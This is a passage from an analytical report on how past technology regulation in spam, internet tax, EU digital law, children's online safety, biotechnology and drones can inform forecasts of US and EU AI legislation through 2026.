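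California's version was the strictest. Davis signed it in September 2003, and it was due to take effect on 1 January 2004. According to Consumer Reports at the time, it was "opt-in", meaning that a company needed a person's consent before sending advertisements, unless the two already did business. On 16 December President Bush signed the CAN-SPAM Act, which took effect on the day California's law would have. The federal act is "opt-out", meaning that marketers may email anyone until that person tells them to stop. It overrides state laws written specifically about commercial email, except for rules against false or deceptive messages, but it does not override general state laws on fraud, trespass and computer crime.

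The deadline set by California's spam law probably explains why Congress finished the CAN-SPAM Act in December 2003, but not why it started. The usual explanation, given in *CAN SPAM Act*, is that California's law forced the marketing industry to ask Congress for something weaker. Chief Marketer's *California Nightmare*, published before the House voted, describes email marketers as frantic and some of them as counting on a federal bill to arrive first. But according to Smith's report, the Direct Marketing Association, the industry's main lobby, gave up on self-regulation and decided to seek legislation in October 2002, eleven months before Davis signed California's law. Senators had introduced the CAN-SPAM bill by April 2003.

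Lawmakers could also support the bill without expecting it to do much. Senator John McCain backed it but said, "will it make much difference? I don't think so." The Senate had passed its version 97 to 0.

Congress faced a similar deadline on privacy but did not pass a federal law before the strict state law took effect. After California passed its privacy law in 2018, companies used the 18 months before it took effect, in January 2020, to lobby for a federal law to replace it. In September 2019, 51 chief executives signed a letter asking for one. Congress has therefore acted before the state law took effect in one of these two cases, so a deadline alone is weak evidence that it will pass a mild federal AI law. California's frontier AI law took effect in January 2026 without any federal response, and Colorado removed its own deadline by postponing its law.

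Internet tax law developed more slowly. In October 1998 Congress passed the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which for three years barred states and cities from placing new taxes on internet access or taxing online sales less favorably than ordinary ones. Thirteen states that already taxed access could continue. The Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2016) lists eight extensions, the longest for seven years and the shortest for 11 days. The ban lapsed between November 2003 and December 2004.

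Congress introduced the ban for three years, but it has now lasted 28. Attempts to make it permanent stalled until February 2016, when supporters added a permanent ban to a customs bill that was very likely to pass. *Internet Tax is Now Permanently Banned* (2016) reports a Senate vote of 75 to 20. The seven states still collecting the tax, which raised $563 million a year in total, had to stop by mid-2020.

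Unlike CAN-SPAM, the tax ban did not replace what it forbade with a federal rule, so supporters of the proposed ten-year pause on state AI laws cited it as a precedent in 2025. In late 2022 that precedent would have made such a pause look fairly likely. The House did pass one, but the Senate rejected it almost unanimously. The comparison had a weakness that forecasters could have seen in advance, since a ban on taxes saves every subscriber money, whereas a pause on AI laws would have suspended protections that voters had asked for. The tax history may be more useful for forecasting how long a pause would last. If Congress adopts a three-year pause, like the one in the June 2026 House draft, a forecaster should not assume that it will end after three years.

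### European statutes

A forecaster could have used two general EU laws to estimate when the AI Act would pass. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs how organisations handle personal data. The Digital Services Act (DSA) sets out how online services must deal with illegal content and requires the largest platforms to assess the risks they create. The DSA became law in November 2022, after the Commission had proposed the AI Act, so the legislative histories of both laws were available before ChatGPT's release.

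| Law | Proposed | Entered into force | Main duties apply | Months to entry into force | Months to application |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | 25 January 2012 | 24 May 2016 | 25 May 2018 | 52 | 76 |
| DSA | 15 December 2020 | 16 November 2022 | 17 February 2024 | 23 | 38 |
| AI Act, as first enacted | 21 April 2021 | 1 August 2024 | 2 August 2026 | 39 | 63 |

The GDPR and the DSA took an average of 37.5 months from proposal to entry into force. Adding that to the date of the AI Act proposal gives early June 2024, about two months before the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. This is an excellent forecast, but it was partly lucky, because the two cases gave a plausible range from March 2023, at the DSA's pace, to August 2025, at the GDPR's. A forecaster who gave more weight to the recent law, or who thought the EU was getting faster at regulating technology, would have been more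 than a year early, and one who focused on the GDPR's difficulties, which included almost 4,000 amendments in Parliament, would have been a year late.

Both earlier laws also began to apply on the dates lawmakers had first set, so a forecaster relying on them would have had no reason to expect the EU to postpone the AI Act's high-risk duties by 16 months. The EU's experience with medical devices would have suggested a delay. Medical devices, like high-risk AI, depend on technical standards and approved testing bodies, and in April 2020 the EU delayed its new medical device rules by a year, a month before they were due to apply. The AI Act took its structure from product safety law, which was therefore a better analogue for delay than the internet laws, even though the AI Act's subject was digital.

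Legal form also affects how soon EU rules can be enforced. The GDPR and the AI Act are *regulations*, which bind companies directly. The EU's opt-in rule on spam was a *directive*, which each country must turn into its own law. The rule took effect in October 2003, and that December, Smith notes, the EU was asking nine countries when they would pass the legislation. A regulation avoids most of that delay, but national authorities still have to enforce it, and many countries were slow to appoint theirs for the AI Act.

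### Children and intimate images

The 1998 tax ban was one of three internet laws in a spending act that Clinton signed on 21 October. The second was the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, or COPPA, which requires websites to get a parent's consent before they collect personal data from a child under 13. It has applied since April 2000. The third, the Child Online Protection Act, made it a crime for commercial websites to show minors harmful material. Courts blocked it on free speech grounds before anyone could enforce it, and the block became final in 2009. The Supreme Court had already struck down the ban on indecent material that Congress passed alongside Section 230. A forecaster who asks only whether Congress will pass a law would count all three 1998 laws as successes, although one was never enforced.

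COPPA is another early rule that shaped later ones. Platforms could avoid asking parents for consent by refusing users under 13, so 13 became the standard minimum age for social media. Governments began to move away from it only recently. Australia passed a minimum age of 16 in November 2024 and has applied it since December 2025. Britain began requiring age checks for pornography in July 2025 under its Online Safety Act of 2023. Many US states have passed similar requirements, and the Supreme Court upheld the Texas version in June 2025. Courts have been less favorable to state limits on minors' social media accounts.

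The Take It Down Act is the clearest recent success in Congress. Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar introduced it in June 2024, the House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and Trump signed it 11 months after its introduction. Platforms had another year, until May 2026, to set up the removal process.

The DEFIANCE Act, a related bill that would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue the people responsible, has done much worse. It passed the Senate in July 2024 and again in January 2026, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee. *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that in November 2026 campaigners were still asking the House to act.

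Broader duties on platforms have been even harder to enact. The Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), first introduced in the Senate in February 2022, would give platforms a "duty of care" to prevent harms to minors such as eating disorders and depression. The Senate passed it by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. In June 2026 the House passed its own bill, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117. According to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026), the House bill would require only "reasonable policies" against certain harms and, after a late compromise, would allow states to pass stricter laws. It would also require parental controls for AI chatbots.

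In August a Senate committee unanimously approved KOSA, leaving the House and Senate to work out their differences (Hagen, 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). The committee advanced four bills that day, on addictive design and AI chatbots, and several senators had called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). In October Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to pass KOSA quickly (Charles, 2026, *Rand Paul Blocks Bipartisan Senate Push to Fast-Track Federal Online Censorship Legislation*).

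A forecaster in 2022 who looked only at COPPA would have guessed that the first federal law on AI harms would protect children or deal with sexual material. That was a good guess, and probably the best specific prediction internet history offered, but KOSA shows its limits. Both subjects attract overwhelming votes, but Congress has found it much easier to ban a narrow category of images than to impose a general duty on platforms, which raises free speech objections and a dispute over state law. A forecaster should therefore ask what a popular bill would require as well as whom it would protect.

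### Was Congress inactive?

People who expected Congress to do little about AI often pointed to social media, on which it had held many hearings but passed few laws. The CSIS essay made a version of this argument in 2023, warning that unresolved disputes over online speech were likely to break any bipartisan agreement on AI if lawmakers tried to regulate content.

Congress has indeed passed no general AI statute. The explanation fits less well, because the hardest disputes since 2025 have been about preemption, and the law on AI-made images, which regulates content, passed with almost no opposition.

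Congress passes narrow internet laws every few years but has never passed a general one, so "inactive" is also too simple a description of its record on social media. In April 2024, for example, it passed a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to the US market. A forecaster at the end of 2022 could have made rough numerical estimates from both patterns.

No general law on either privacy or platforms passed in the 27 years from 1996 to 2022. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has not yet happened, puts the probability of at least one passing in the next four years at 4/(27 + 4 + 1), or about 13%. That was a sensible forecast for a general AI statute by the end of 2026.

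The chance of a narrow law can be estimated from the six federal acts described above that date from before 2023: Section 230, the three acts of 1998, CAN-SPAM and the sex trafficking law of 2018. Six acts in 27 years is 0.22 a year. If such laws arrive at random at a steady rate, the chance of at least one in four years is 1 − e^(−0.89), or 59%. But the three acts of 1998 passed in one spending bill, and counting them as a single occasion lowers the figure to 45%. Adding other laws, such as the 2000 law on electronic signatures and the 2016 law against ticket-buying bots, raises it again. A narrow AI law has since passed, the Take It Down Act, if one accepts a law about intimate images in general, including AI-made ones, as a law about AI.

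These estimates don't account for changes in how Congress behaves from year to year. Members often wait until the end of a session and attach their bills to legislation that has to pass, as they did with the tax ban in 2016. Mollenkamp reports that senators hoped to do this again in late 2026 with a bill that would let more victims of child sexual exploitation sue platforms. They had put it in an amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill, which Congress was still working on in early December.

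## Biotechnology

In 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, two scientists in California, spliced together genes from different sources and got a bacterium to copy them. The technique, called *recombinant DNA*, became the basis of genetic engineering. As with privacy, the United States and Europe ended up with very different laws. The technology can't explain the difference, because both started with the same technique and similar guidelines.

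### The pause and the guidelines

In July 1974, scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford published a letter asking colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments, such as inserting DNA from tumour viruses into bacteria. They feared that an altered microbe might escape and spread cancer. They could not enforce the request, but Berg later wrote, in an account that Vermeer quotes, that university and industry laboratories all observed it. Berg was not a neutral witness, but no one has documented a serious breach.

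In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide whether to end the pause. Most were scientists, but Vermeer notes that lawyers, journalists, officials and a Soviet delegation also came. They agreed that the work should resume, with stricter precautions for experiments judged riskier. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned this idea into guidelines, issued in June 1976, 23 months after the letter. The guidelines set four levels of physical containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories. Riskier experiments also had to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, and a few kinds of experiment were prohibited.

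The NIH guidelines are an example of *soft law*, meaning rules without direct legal force. They worked mainly because NIH made them a condition of its grants, and most of the relevant laboratories depended on those grants. When Martin Cline of the University of California tried gene therapy on two patients abroad in 1980 without approval, NIH withdrew some of his funding. It also helped that the field was small and its leading members had asked for rules. NIH could also revise the guidelines without a vote in Congress, and it began to loosen them in 1978, as evidence grew that the usual laboratory bacteria were unlikely to cause disease.

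Boyer and the investor Robert Swanson had founded Genentech two months before the guidelines came out, but the guidelines did not bind private companies that took no NIH money. NIH funded research and had no authority to inspect or fine businesses. From 1980 it reviewed plans that companies chose to submit. Many submitted them, partly because ignoring the accepted standard would have looked bad in court after an accident.

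Soft law did less well with CRISPR, a cheap and precise method of editing genes that spread through laboratories worldwide after 2012. Scientists called for a halt to its use on human embryos that would become babies, but in 2018 a Chinese researcher announced that he had edited such embryos. According to Vermeer, other researchers had known about his work and had not stopped him. A Chinese court sent him to prison for three years. When scientists then called for a formal global moratorium, many leading colleagues opposed it.

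### Cambridge, Congress and the Coordinated Framework

Lawmakers saw that the NIH guidelines did not bind private firms. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, alarmed by Harvard's plans for a new laboratory, asked for a temporary halt to the riskier experiments and appointed a board of residents to study them. The board recommended letting the work go ahead. In February 1977 the council passed an ordinance that made the NIH guidelines binding within the city, with a few additions. Maryland and New York then passed laws that also extended the guidelines to research NIH did not fund. Biogen still set up in Cambridge a few years later, and the city became one of the world's main centres of biotechnology.

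A committee of federal agencies concluded in 1977 that existing statutes could not cover all recombinant DNA work and recommended a new one. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills. Senator Edward Kennedy's would have created a national commission to regulate the research, while Representative Paul Rogers wanted to extend the NIH guidelines to everyone. They also disagreed about whether federal rules should override local ones like Cambridge's. Many scientists, including some who had supported the pause, lobbied against the bills, citing the new evidence on safety. Kennedy gave up on his bill late in 1977, a milder House bill stalled in 1978, and neither chamber passed a bill.

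Congress did not pass a statute within two years of the spring of 1977, though a forecaster at the time would have had good reasons to expect one. The public was worried, the administration was in favour, a committee of agencies had found a gap in the law, and senior members of both chambers had bills. A forecast based on this inside view would have been badly wrong because the bills depended on a level of alarm that was falling by the month, and soft law had made the problem look less urgent.

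The government took up regulation again when companies wanted to release modified organisms outdoors. NIH approved a field test of bacteria altered to protect crops from frost, but a federal judge blocked it in 1984 after the activist Jeremy Rifkin sued. Companies now had reason to want clearer federal rules. In June 1986 the White House published the Coordinated Framework for Regulation of Biotechnology, which divided responsibility among three agencies under existing statutes. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) covered food and medicines, the Department of Agriculture covered plants, and the Environmental Protection Agency covered pesticides and microbes. The agencies were to regulate products based on what they do rather than how they are made.

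The framework has lasted 40 years, but old statutes cover new products unevenly. The Department of Agriculture's authority rested on laws against plant pests, so a plant came under its rules if its makers had used DNA from a pest. In 2011 the department decided that it could not regulate a genetically engineered lawn grass, because the company had inserted the genes with a "gene gun" and used no pest DNA. The department rewrote its rules in 2020, but a federal court threw out the new version in 2024, which revived the old one.

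### Europe's different course

In the 1970s most European governments followed American or British laboratory guidelines and loosened them on much the same schedule. European policy changed course with two EU directives in April 1990. The first covered work in laboratories and factories, and the second covered releasing modified organisms into the environment, including selling them. The second required companies to get approval before selling a genetically modified organism (GMO), even one no more dangerous than an ordinary plant, because the requirement depended on how the organism was made.

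The EU approved a few genetically modified products at first. In March 1996 the British government admitted a probable link between "mad cow disease" and a fatal human illness, after years of assuring people that beef was safe. The first large shipments of American modified soya arrived that autumn. The new crops had nothing to do with the disease, but many Europeans no longer trusted officials who said food was safe. After October 1998 the EU stopped approving new modified crops and foods. In June 1999 five governments, including those of France and Italy, declared that they would block approvals until the EU had stricter rules on labelling and tracing.

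No law imposed this freeze, and the 1990 directive stayed in force until the EU replaced it with a stricter one in 2001. The EU added two regulations on food, labelling and traceability in 2003. During the freeze, the United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, whose panel later found that it had caused undue delay. Approvals resumed in May 2004 with a variety of sweetcorn, but most were for imports. Only one modified crop, an insect-resistant maize approved in 1998, is grown commercially in the EU, and since 2015 national governments have been able to ban cultivation in their own territory.

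Gene editing then raised the question of what counted as a GMO. The 2001 directive exempted *mutagenesis*, which alters a plant's own DNA without adding foreign genes, because breeders had long used radiation and chemicals to cause random mutations. CRISPR makes such changes more precisely. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice held that the exemption covered only older methods with a long safety record, so gene-edited plants needed full approval. According to Food Online's *The European Parliament Approves The New Legislation On New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* (2026), approval could take more than ten years and cost up to €10 million.

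The legislature took years to reverse the court's ruling. According to the European Commission, the Council asked for a study in November 2019, the study appeared in April 2021, and the Commission proposed a new regulation on 5 July 2023. Parliament and the Council adopted it on 17 June 2026. It entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028, almost exactly ten years after the ruling. Until then, the 2001 rules cover gene-edited plants.

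*Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2026) describes how the regulation sorts these plants into two categories. Category 1 plants are equivalent to ones that conventional breeding could produce, and regulators will treat them as conventional after a check. Category 2 plants stay under an adapted version of the GMO rules. Regnault-Roger and colleagues note that farm animals and microorganisms still have no such route. Opposition also remains strong, with six governments voting against the Council's position and three abstaining (Council of the EU, 2026).

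Slovakia and a group led by German organic plant breeders have since gone to the EU courts, according to GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules*. Slovakia argues that all gene-edited plants are GMOs because the court ruled so in 2018, according to SAFE (2026), a food safety group that supports the case. This argument looks weak because the court was interpreting a directive that legislators were free to change. An appeal to the precautionary principle, which is in the EU treaties, may do better. The organisations that asked the Slovak government to act included that principle among their objections, according to TASR's *PM Fico*.

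### Early fear as a predictor

Early public alarm about biotechnology did not reliably predict how strict the law would be decades later. In 1977, American lawmakers were debating a national commission while most of Europe was content with guidelines, so a forecast based on public alarm would have had the United States ending up with the stricter law. By 2004, Europe's law was stricter. A forecast based on European fear in 1999 would have done better, because Europe's strict rules lasted more than 25 years, but it would have missed their loosening in 2026.

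Part of the reason is that people's fears changed. At first they worried that a laboratory would cause an epidemic, and experiments could reduce that worry. Later they worried about food, corporate control of seeds and whether they could trust officials, and no laboratory result could settle those concerns. A forecaster using public concern about AI as evidence should therefore ask whether new findings could remove that concern. The answer is of limited help, because nobody in 1977 could have predicted mad cow disease.

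### Vermont's label

Food labelling is the one part of American biotechnology law in which Congress passed a general rule, and it did so to override a state. In 1992 the FDA decided that companies need not label a food merely because it was made with genetic engineering, and campaigners turned to the states. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Labeling Genetically Engineered Foods* (2016), ballot measures to require labels failed in California, Colorado and Washington, while Connecticut and Maine passed laws that would take effect only once enough nearby states had joined them. In May 2014 Vermont passed Act 120, which had no such condition and required labels from 1 July 2016.

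Industry groups sued the following month, but a federal judge declined to block the law. In July 2015 the House voted 275 to 150 for a bill that would have made labels voluntary and overridden the states. The Senate's version would also have made labels voluntary at first, but mandatory if disclosure did not reach 70%, according to the Senate Republican Policy Committee's *S. 764* (2016). On 16 March 2016 it received 48 votes for and 49 against, short of the 60 it needed to advance. Jalonick (2016), in *Senate effort to block food labeling of modified food stalls*, called the vote a setback for the food industry.

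At that date, the evidence strongly suggested that Congress would not override Vermont's law. National Law Review's *Genetically Modified Labeling* (2016) reported the next day that many had seen the failed bill as the best chance to act before the law began. On 23 June, however, the Senate Agriculture Committee's Republican chairman, Pat Roberts, and its senior Democrat, Debbie Stabenow, announced a compromise. The Senate passed it by 63 votes to 30 on 7 July, and the House by 306 to 117 a week later. President Obama signed it on 29 July, four weeks after the Vermont law took effect. Vermont stopped enforcing its law on 2 August, according to the state Attorney General's *GE Food Labeling Rule* (2016).

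So a question in March about whether Congress would override Vermont *before* 1 July would have resolved "no", and the same question about the end of 2016 would have resolved "yes". A forecaster who gave the second question a 20% chance would have had a Brier score of 0.64. (The Brier score is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25.)

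#### Why Congress acted

Vermont's attorney general, William Sorrell, said that "[w]ithout question" the state's law had spurred the federal government into action, according to Vermont Business Magazine's *Vermont Attorney General Sorrell will not enforce GMO food labeling law*. He had an interest in saying so, but a Senate Agriculture Committee report from the other side of the argument, *S. 2609, Related to Roberts Senate Amendment #4935 to S. 764* (2016), largely supports his claim. It describes the legislation's purpose as overriding state labelling laws and mentions the start date of Vermont's law. Still, Vermont had passed the law two years earlier, and federal action also depended on several other conditions.

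Vermont has about 600,000 people, but its law imposed costs far beyond the state because food companies package for a national market. According to IDFA, the dairy industry's trade association, the law led some companies to change their labels and others to pause shipments to Vermont. Six other legislatures were considering their own laws. The industry had failed to block Vermont's law in court and had no other quick way to avoid it.

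Congress could also treat disclosure as a marketing matter. Federal agencies agreed that the foods were as safe as others, so members did not have to settle a dispute about danger, and according to the committee report the disclosure duty has nothing to do with safety. Congressional leaders could also skip several legislative stages by replacing the text of S. 764, which had begun as a bill to renew a marine research programme, because both chambers had already passed versions of it.

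The bargain was probably the decisive change between March and July. Supporters of labels got a federal disclosure requirement, which most Democrats had demanded. Companies could comply with words, a symbol or a scannable code, and the text beside the code had to read "Scan here for more food information", with no mention of genetic engineering. The committee report confirms that the law allows no federal fines or recalls. Some critics objected that shoppers without smartphones would learn nothing, while others thought that any compulsory label implied a danger that did not exist.

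#### What replaced the state law

The U.S. Congress' *National Bioengineered Food Disclosure Standard* (2016) removed state labelling rules at once but did not immediately replace them. It also barred states from requiring their own labels on restaurant food, which the federal standard exempts. The Department of Agriculture had two years to write the federal rule and took about five months longer. Companies did not have to comply until January 2022, so for five and a half years no mandatory labelling law was operating anywhere in the country.

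The rule was also narrower than supporters had been led to expect. In June 2016 the department's lawyers told Stabenow that it had authority to cover all the commercial engineered crops used in food, but its final rule exempted highly refined ingredients, such as sugar and oil, in which tests cannot detect modified DNA. EU law requires a label on oil from modified soya whether or not any DNA survives. In October 2025 a US appeals court ruled against the exemption, as Eichenberger explains at the National Agricultural Law Center. The department has until 1 January 2028 to fix the rule, according to *Court Sets January 1, 2028 Deadline to Address Key USDA Bioengineered Rule*, a note from the law firm Wiley. By then, it will have been unsettled for more than eleven years after the statute which foods need a label. Zimmerman (2026), in *More ultraprocessed foods could carry GMO labels after court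 ruling*, expects the ruling to lead to labels on more processed foods.

### Predictions for AI

The table sets out what a forecaster at the end of 2022 could reasonably have drawn from each side of the Atlantic.

| Question | From American biotechnology | From European biotechnology | AI record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First response | Voluntary rules, written with the researchers | Guidelines, followed years later by binding law | Voluntary commitments in the US; in the EU, a binding proposal before ChatGPT |
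| General statute | Bills fail; existing agencies share the work | One EU-wide law | None from Congress; the EU's Act in force since August 2024 |
| Approval before release | Only where older product laws already require it | Required for every product | Not required for general-purpose models in either |
| Local action | Cities and states make voluntary rules binding | National governments block what the EU would allow | California and New York have made disclosure practices binding |
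| First major loosening | Within about three years | After about 25 years | The EU postponed its high-risk duties within two years |

The American column is a good guide to federal AI law. A forecaster using it would have expected Congress to debate at length without passing a general statute, and the White House to assign tasks to existing agencies, as President Biden did in October 2023. But the column is misleading about how long such an arrangement lasts. The 1986 framework survived every change of administration, probably because companies had come to rely on it, whereas Biden's successor revoked his order before anyone had much reason to defend it.

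The most useful prediction from the history of biotechnology regulation is that states may turn voluntary standards into law. Cambridge, Massachusetts, and the states of Maryland and New York took standards that researchers had accepted voluntarily and made them compulsory for everyone in their territory. California did something similar with SB 53, which requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks, as several already did by choice. A forecaster trying to predict the next state AI law might therefore start with what the leading companies already do.

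The European column correctly predicts a general law, but one stricter than the AI Act. The Act mostly regulates uses, although it also regulates by how a model was made, presuming that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The column also does not predict how quickly the EU would loosen its rules. Parliament approved the delay to the AI Act on 16 June 2026 and the gene-editing regulation a day later. The AI Act was two years old and the GMO framework was 25, yet both were loosened while European leaders were worried about competitiveness. This suggests that the political climate may matter more than a rule's age, which is a reason not to use the GMO rules as evidence that EU technology law is slow to loosen.

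The EU's gene-editing regulation took 36 months from proposal to entry into force, close to the AI Act's 39. The two laws average 37.5 months, as do the GDPR and the DSA. At that pace, a new EU proposal on AI in early 2027 would enter into force around the spring of 2030, give or take more than a year.

The federal law that overrode Vermont's food-labelling law, like CAN-SPAM, replaced state rules with a weaker federal duty. The ten-year pause on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected, included no federal duty. The June 2026 House draft did, so on this evidence it had a better chance than the pause. But no federal agency has declared frontier AI safe, so Congress can't set aside the question of danger as it did with food. Complying with California's AI law also costs a developer far less than relabelling a national food supply. Congress acted on food labels four weeks after Vermont's law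 took effect, so its record on meeting state deadlines was worse there than on spam but better than on privacy. If Congress does override state AI laws, forecasters should check whether the override begins on signing while the federal duty waits for an agency to write rules, because that order left a gap of several years in food labelling.

#### A small, publicly funded field

The usual objection to comparing AI with Asilomar is that recombinant DNA was then a small academic field with one dominant funder. Large, competing private companies develop frontier AI, and no government agency provides most of their funding. *Lessons from the Past for Regulating AI* describes the open letter of March 2023, which asked all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer paused. The 1974 pause covered a few named experiments, and the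 people who asked for it were largely the people who would have to stop work.

Defenders of the comparison reply that frontier AI took a similar first step. In July 2023 seven leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House on testing, security and disclosure, and more companies signed up later. A forecaster who expected soft law first would have been right in the United States, but this doesn't answer the objection, which concerns enforcement. NIH could cut off a grant, while the White House had no similar power over the companies. State legislatures later gave some of the commitments legal force.

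The objection also weakens Vermeer's own suggestion that the genetic engineering model may suit AI that is widely accessible but could pose great risks. The conditions of 1976 are hardest to reproduce for such AI, because people can run a downloaded model without asking anyone for funding. CRISPR, which also became cheap and widely available, is a closer precedent.

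## Drones

American law covered small drones before companies began selling them, whereas Congress and agencies had to decide whether to regulate internet platforms and gene splicing at all. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft and pilots, and federal law defines an aircraft as any contrivance designed to fly in the air, which includes small drones. Companies therefore needed the FAA to write rules before they could use drones, and in 2012 Congress set deadlines for those rules.

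### Prohibited unless exempt

The FAA's *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016) explains why a business could not simply fly a drone. The aircraft had to be registered and have an airworthiness certificate. The operator needed a pilot's licence, which for paid work required 250 hours of flying, most of it irrelevant to drones. A 1968 rule also required pilots to "see and avoid" other aircraft, and the FAA read this as requiring someone on board.

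Since 1981 the FAA had only asked hobbyists to follow voluntary guidelines, and it exempted them when it announced in 2007 that commercial drones must follow mandatory rules. The boundary between hobby and commercial drones was disputed. In 2013 the FAA fined Raphael Pirker, who had filmed a university campus from the air, but a judge ruled that his drone was a model aircraft outside the agency's rules. The National Transportation Safety Board reversed that ruling in November 2014.

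In February 2012 the U.S. Congress ordered the FAA to integrate civil drones safely into American airspace by 30 September 2015. The same law let the FAA approve low-risk flights in the meantime and barred the agency from making rules for model aircraft flown as a hobby under a national club's safety guidelines. The FAA granted its first commercial exemptions, to film-makers, in September 2014. It had approved more than 500 by June 2015 and thousands a year later.

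The small-drone rule, published on 28 June 2016 and in force from 29 August, replaced most of these exemptions with a general permission. Anyone aged 16 or over who passes a written test and a security check can fly a drone under 55 pounds for business. The FAA put the cost of qualifying at about $150. The rule originally limited flights to daylight or twilight, usually below 400 feet, within the operator's sight and not over bystanders, but operators could apply for waivers of most of these limits.

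### How late each step was

The table compares the main steps with their legal deadlines.

| Step | Deadline | Done | Months late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integration plan sent to Congress | 14 February 2013 | 6 November 2013 | 9 |
| Final rule on small drones | 14 August 2014 | 28 June 2016 | 22 |
| Safe integration of civil drones | 30 September 2015 | Not complete | More than 130 |
| Rule or guidance on remote identification | July 2018 | 15 January 2021 | 30 |
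| Proposed rule on flights beyond the operator's sight | September 2024 | 7 August 2025 | 11 |
| Final rule on those flights | 7 December 2026 | Under review on 8 December | Just overdue |

The second deadline is open to dispute. Congress told the FAA to finish the small-drone rule within 18 months of sending Congress the integration plan. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2015), a report by Congress's auditors, counts from the date the plan was due, which gives a deadline of August 2014. The FAA sent the plan nine months late, so counting from the date it arrived moves the deadline to May 2015 and makes the rule 14 months late rather than 22. A forecasting question about whether an agency will meet its deadline should state the date, because a deadline that depends on an earlier step moves when that step is late.

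The FAA missed smaller deadlines too. *FAA Faces Significant Barriers To Safely Integrate Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2014), an audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, lists 17 provisions of the 2012 act that had deadlines. Nine of the deadlines had passed, and the FAA had missed all nine at least in part, by a median of about ten months.

The auditors blamed several causes. Drones could not reliably detect other aircraft and sometimes lost their radio link. Industry and government had worked on performance standards for over nine years without agreeing. The White House budget office had required substantial changes to one planning document. FAA officials blamed the latest delay to the small-drone proposal mainly on privacy concerns. The final rule imposed no privacy duties, so an issue may delay a rule without being regulated by it.

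Auditors' predictions about the drone rules were much more accurate than the deadlines in the statute. In June 2014 the DOT Office of Inspector General correctly predicted that the FAA would miss both the small-drone deadline and the 2015 integration deadline. In July 2015 the GAO warned that the small-drone rule might not arrive until late 2016 or early 2017. That estimate was several months too late, while the statutory date was almost two years too early.

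Australia, Canada, France and Britain moved sooner than the United States. All four had established drone rules by 2015, and Britain had 483 approved commercial operators. The GAO points out that American airspace is harder to manage, with more than 300,000 private and business aircraft compared with about 20,000 in Britain. This may explain some of the difference, but not why Congress set deadlines that the FAA could not meet.

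### Hobbyists and tracking

The FAA issued its fastest drone rule even though Congress had forbidden it. Reports of drones flying dangerously had risen from 3 in February and March 2014 to 97 in the same months of 2015, though the FAA thought people had also become more likely to report them. In October 2015 the agency asked for ideas on registration, and eight weeks later it published a rule requiring hobbyists to register for $5 or face penalties of up to three years in prison.

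John Taylor, a hobbyist near Washington, challenged the registration rule and argued his own case. In *John Taylor v. Michael Huerta*, Kavanaugh (2017), writing for a federal appeals court, struck down the rule for model aircraft because the 2012 act barred any rule on them. "Statutory interpretation does not get much simpler," he wrote. He added that Congress was free to change the law, and within seven months Congress restored the rule in the annual defence act of December 2017. Rupprecht Law, the site of a lawyer involved in the challenge, quotes the clause. In October 2018 Congress repealed the bar on model aircraft rules, and hobbyists now also have to pass an online safety test.

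The next step was *remote identification*, which requires most drones to broadcast their identity and location, along with the position of the operator or the take-off point. The U.S. Congress called for standards in a 2016 act. If the FAA had taken each step on time, it would have issued a rule or guidance by July 2018. It published the final rule in January 2021, required operators to comply from September 2023, and held off penalties until March 2024 because the broadcasting equipment was scarce. The rule came 30 months after the original target, and enforcement began 68 months after it.

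Police and security agencies wanted to know who was flying a drone before the FAA let more drones fly over crowds. So when the FAA proposed in 2019 to allow routine flights at night and over people, it said it would finish its policy on remote identification first. It published both final rules on the same day.

### Flights beyond the operator's sight

Much of the commercial value of drones depends on flying them further than the operator can see, for example to deliver parcels or inspect pipelines. In *Beyond Line of Sight*, Badgi (2026) expects that a general rule allowing such flights will transform emergency response, infrastructure inspection and logistics. Without one, operators have to seek individual approvals, much as all commercial operators did before 2016.

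A 2024 act gave the FAA four months to propose this rule and another 16 months after publication to finish it. The FAA proposed the rule almost 11 months late, which moved the second deadline from January to December 2026. In June 2025, President Trump had also ordered the FAA to finish the rule within 240 days, by the start of February 2026. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reports that the final text had been with the White House office that reviews regulations since 10 July and was still there on 8 December.

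The main dispute is over whether some crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position should have to yield to drones, as the proposal would require. The aircraft owners' association AOPA wants drones to be able to detect and avoid every aircraft. The FAA reopened public comment on this question in January 2026. The drone industry's trade association is pressing for the rule to be issued. According to the FAA's *Public Involvement and Environmental Review for Drone Operations*, the agency is still working towards full integration.

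Drones differ from technologies that start out unregulated mainly in that drone companies pressed for rules. Commercial drone flights were illegal until an agency permitted them, so every month of delay cost the companies money. For the same reason, the 2016 drone rule was a deregulatory measure even though it ran to 150 pages. When an activity is legal until someone restricts it, as in privacy law and the early years of biotechnology, companies can live with delay and often prefer it.

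### Cities, states and the airspace

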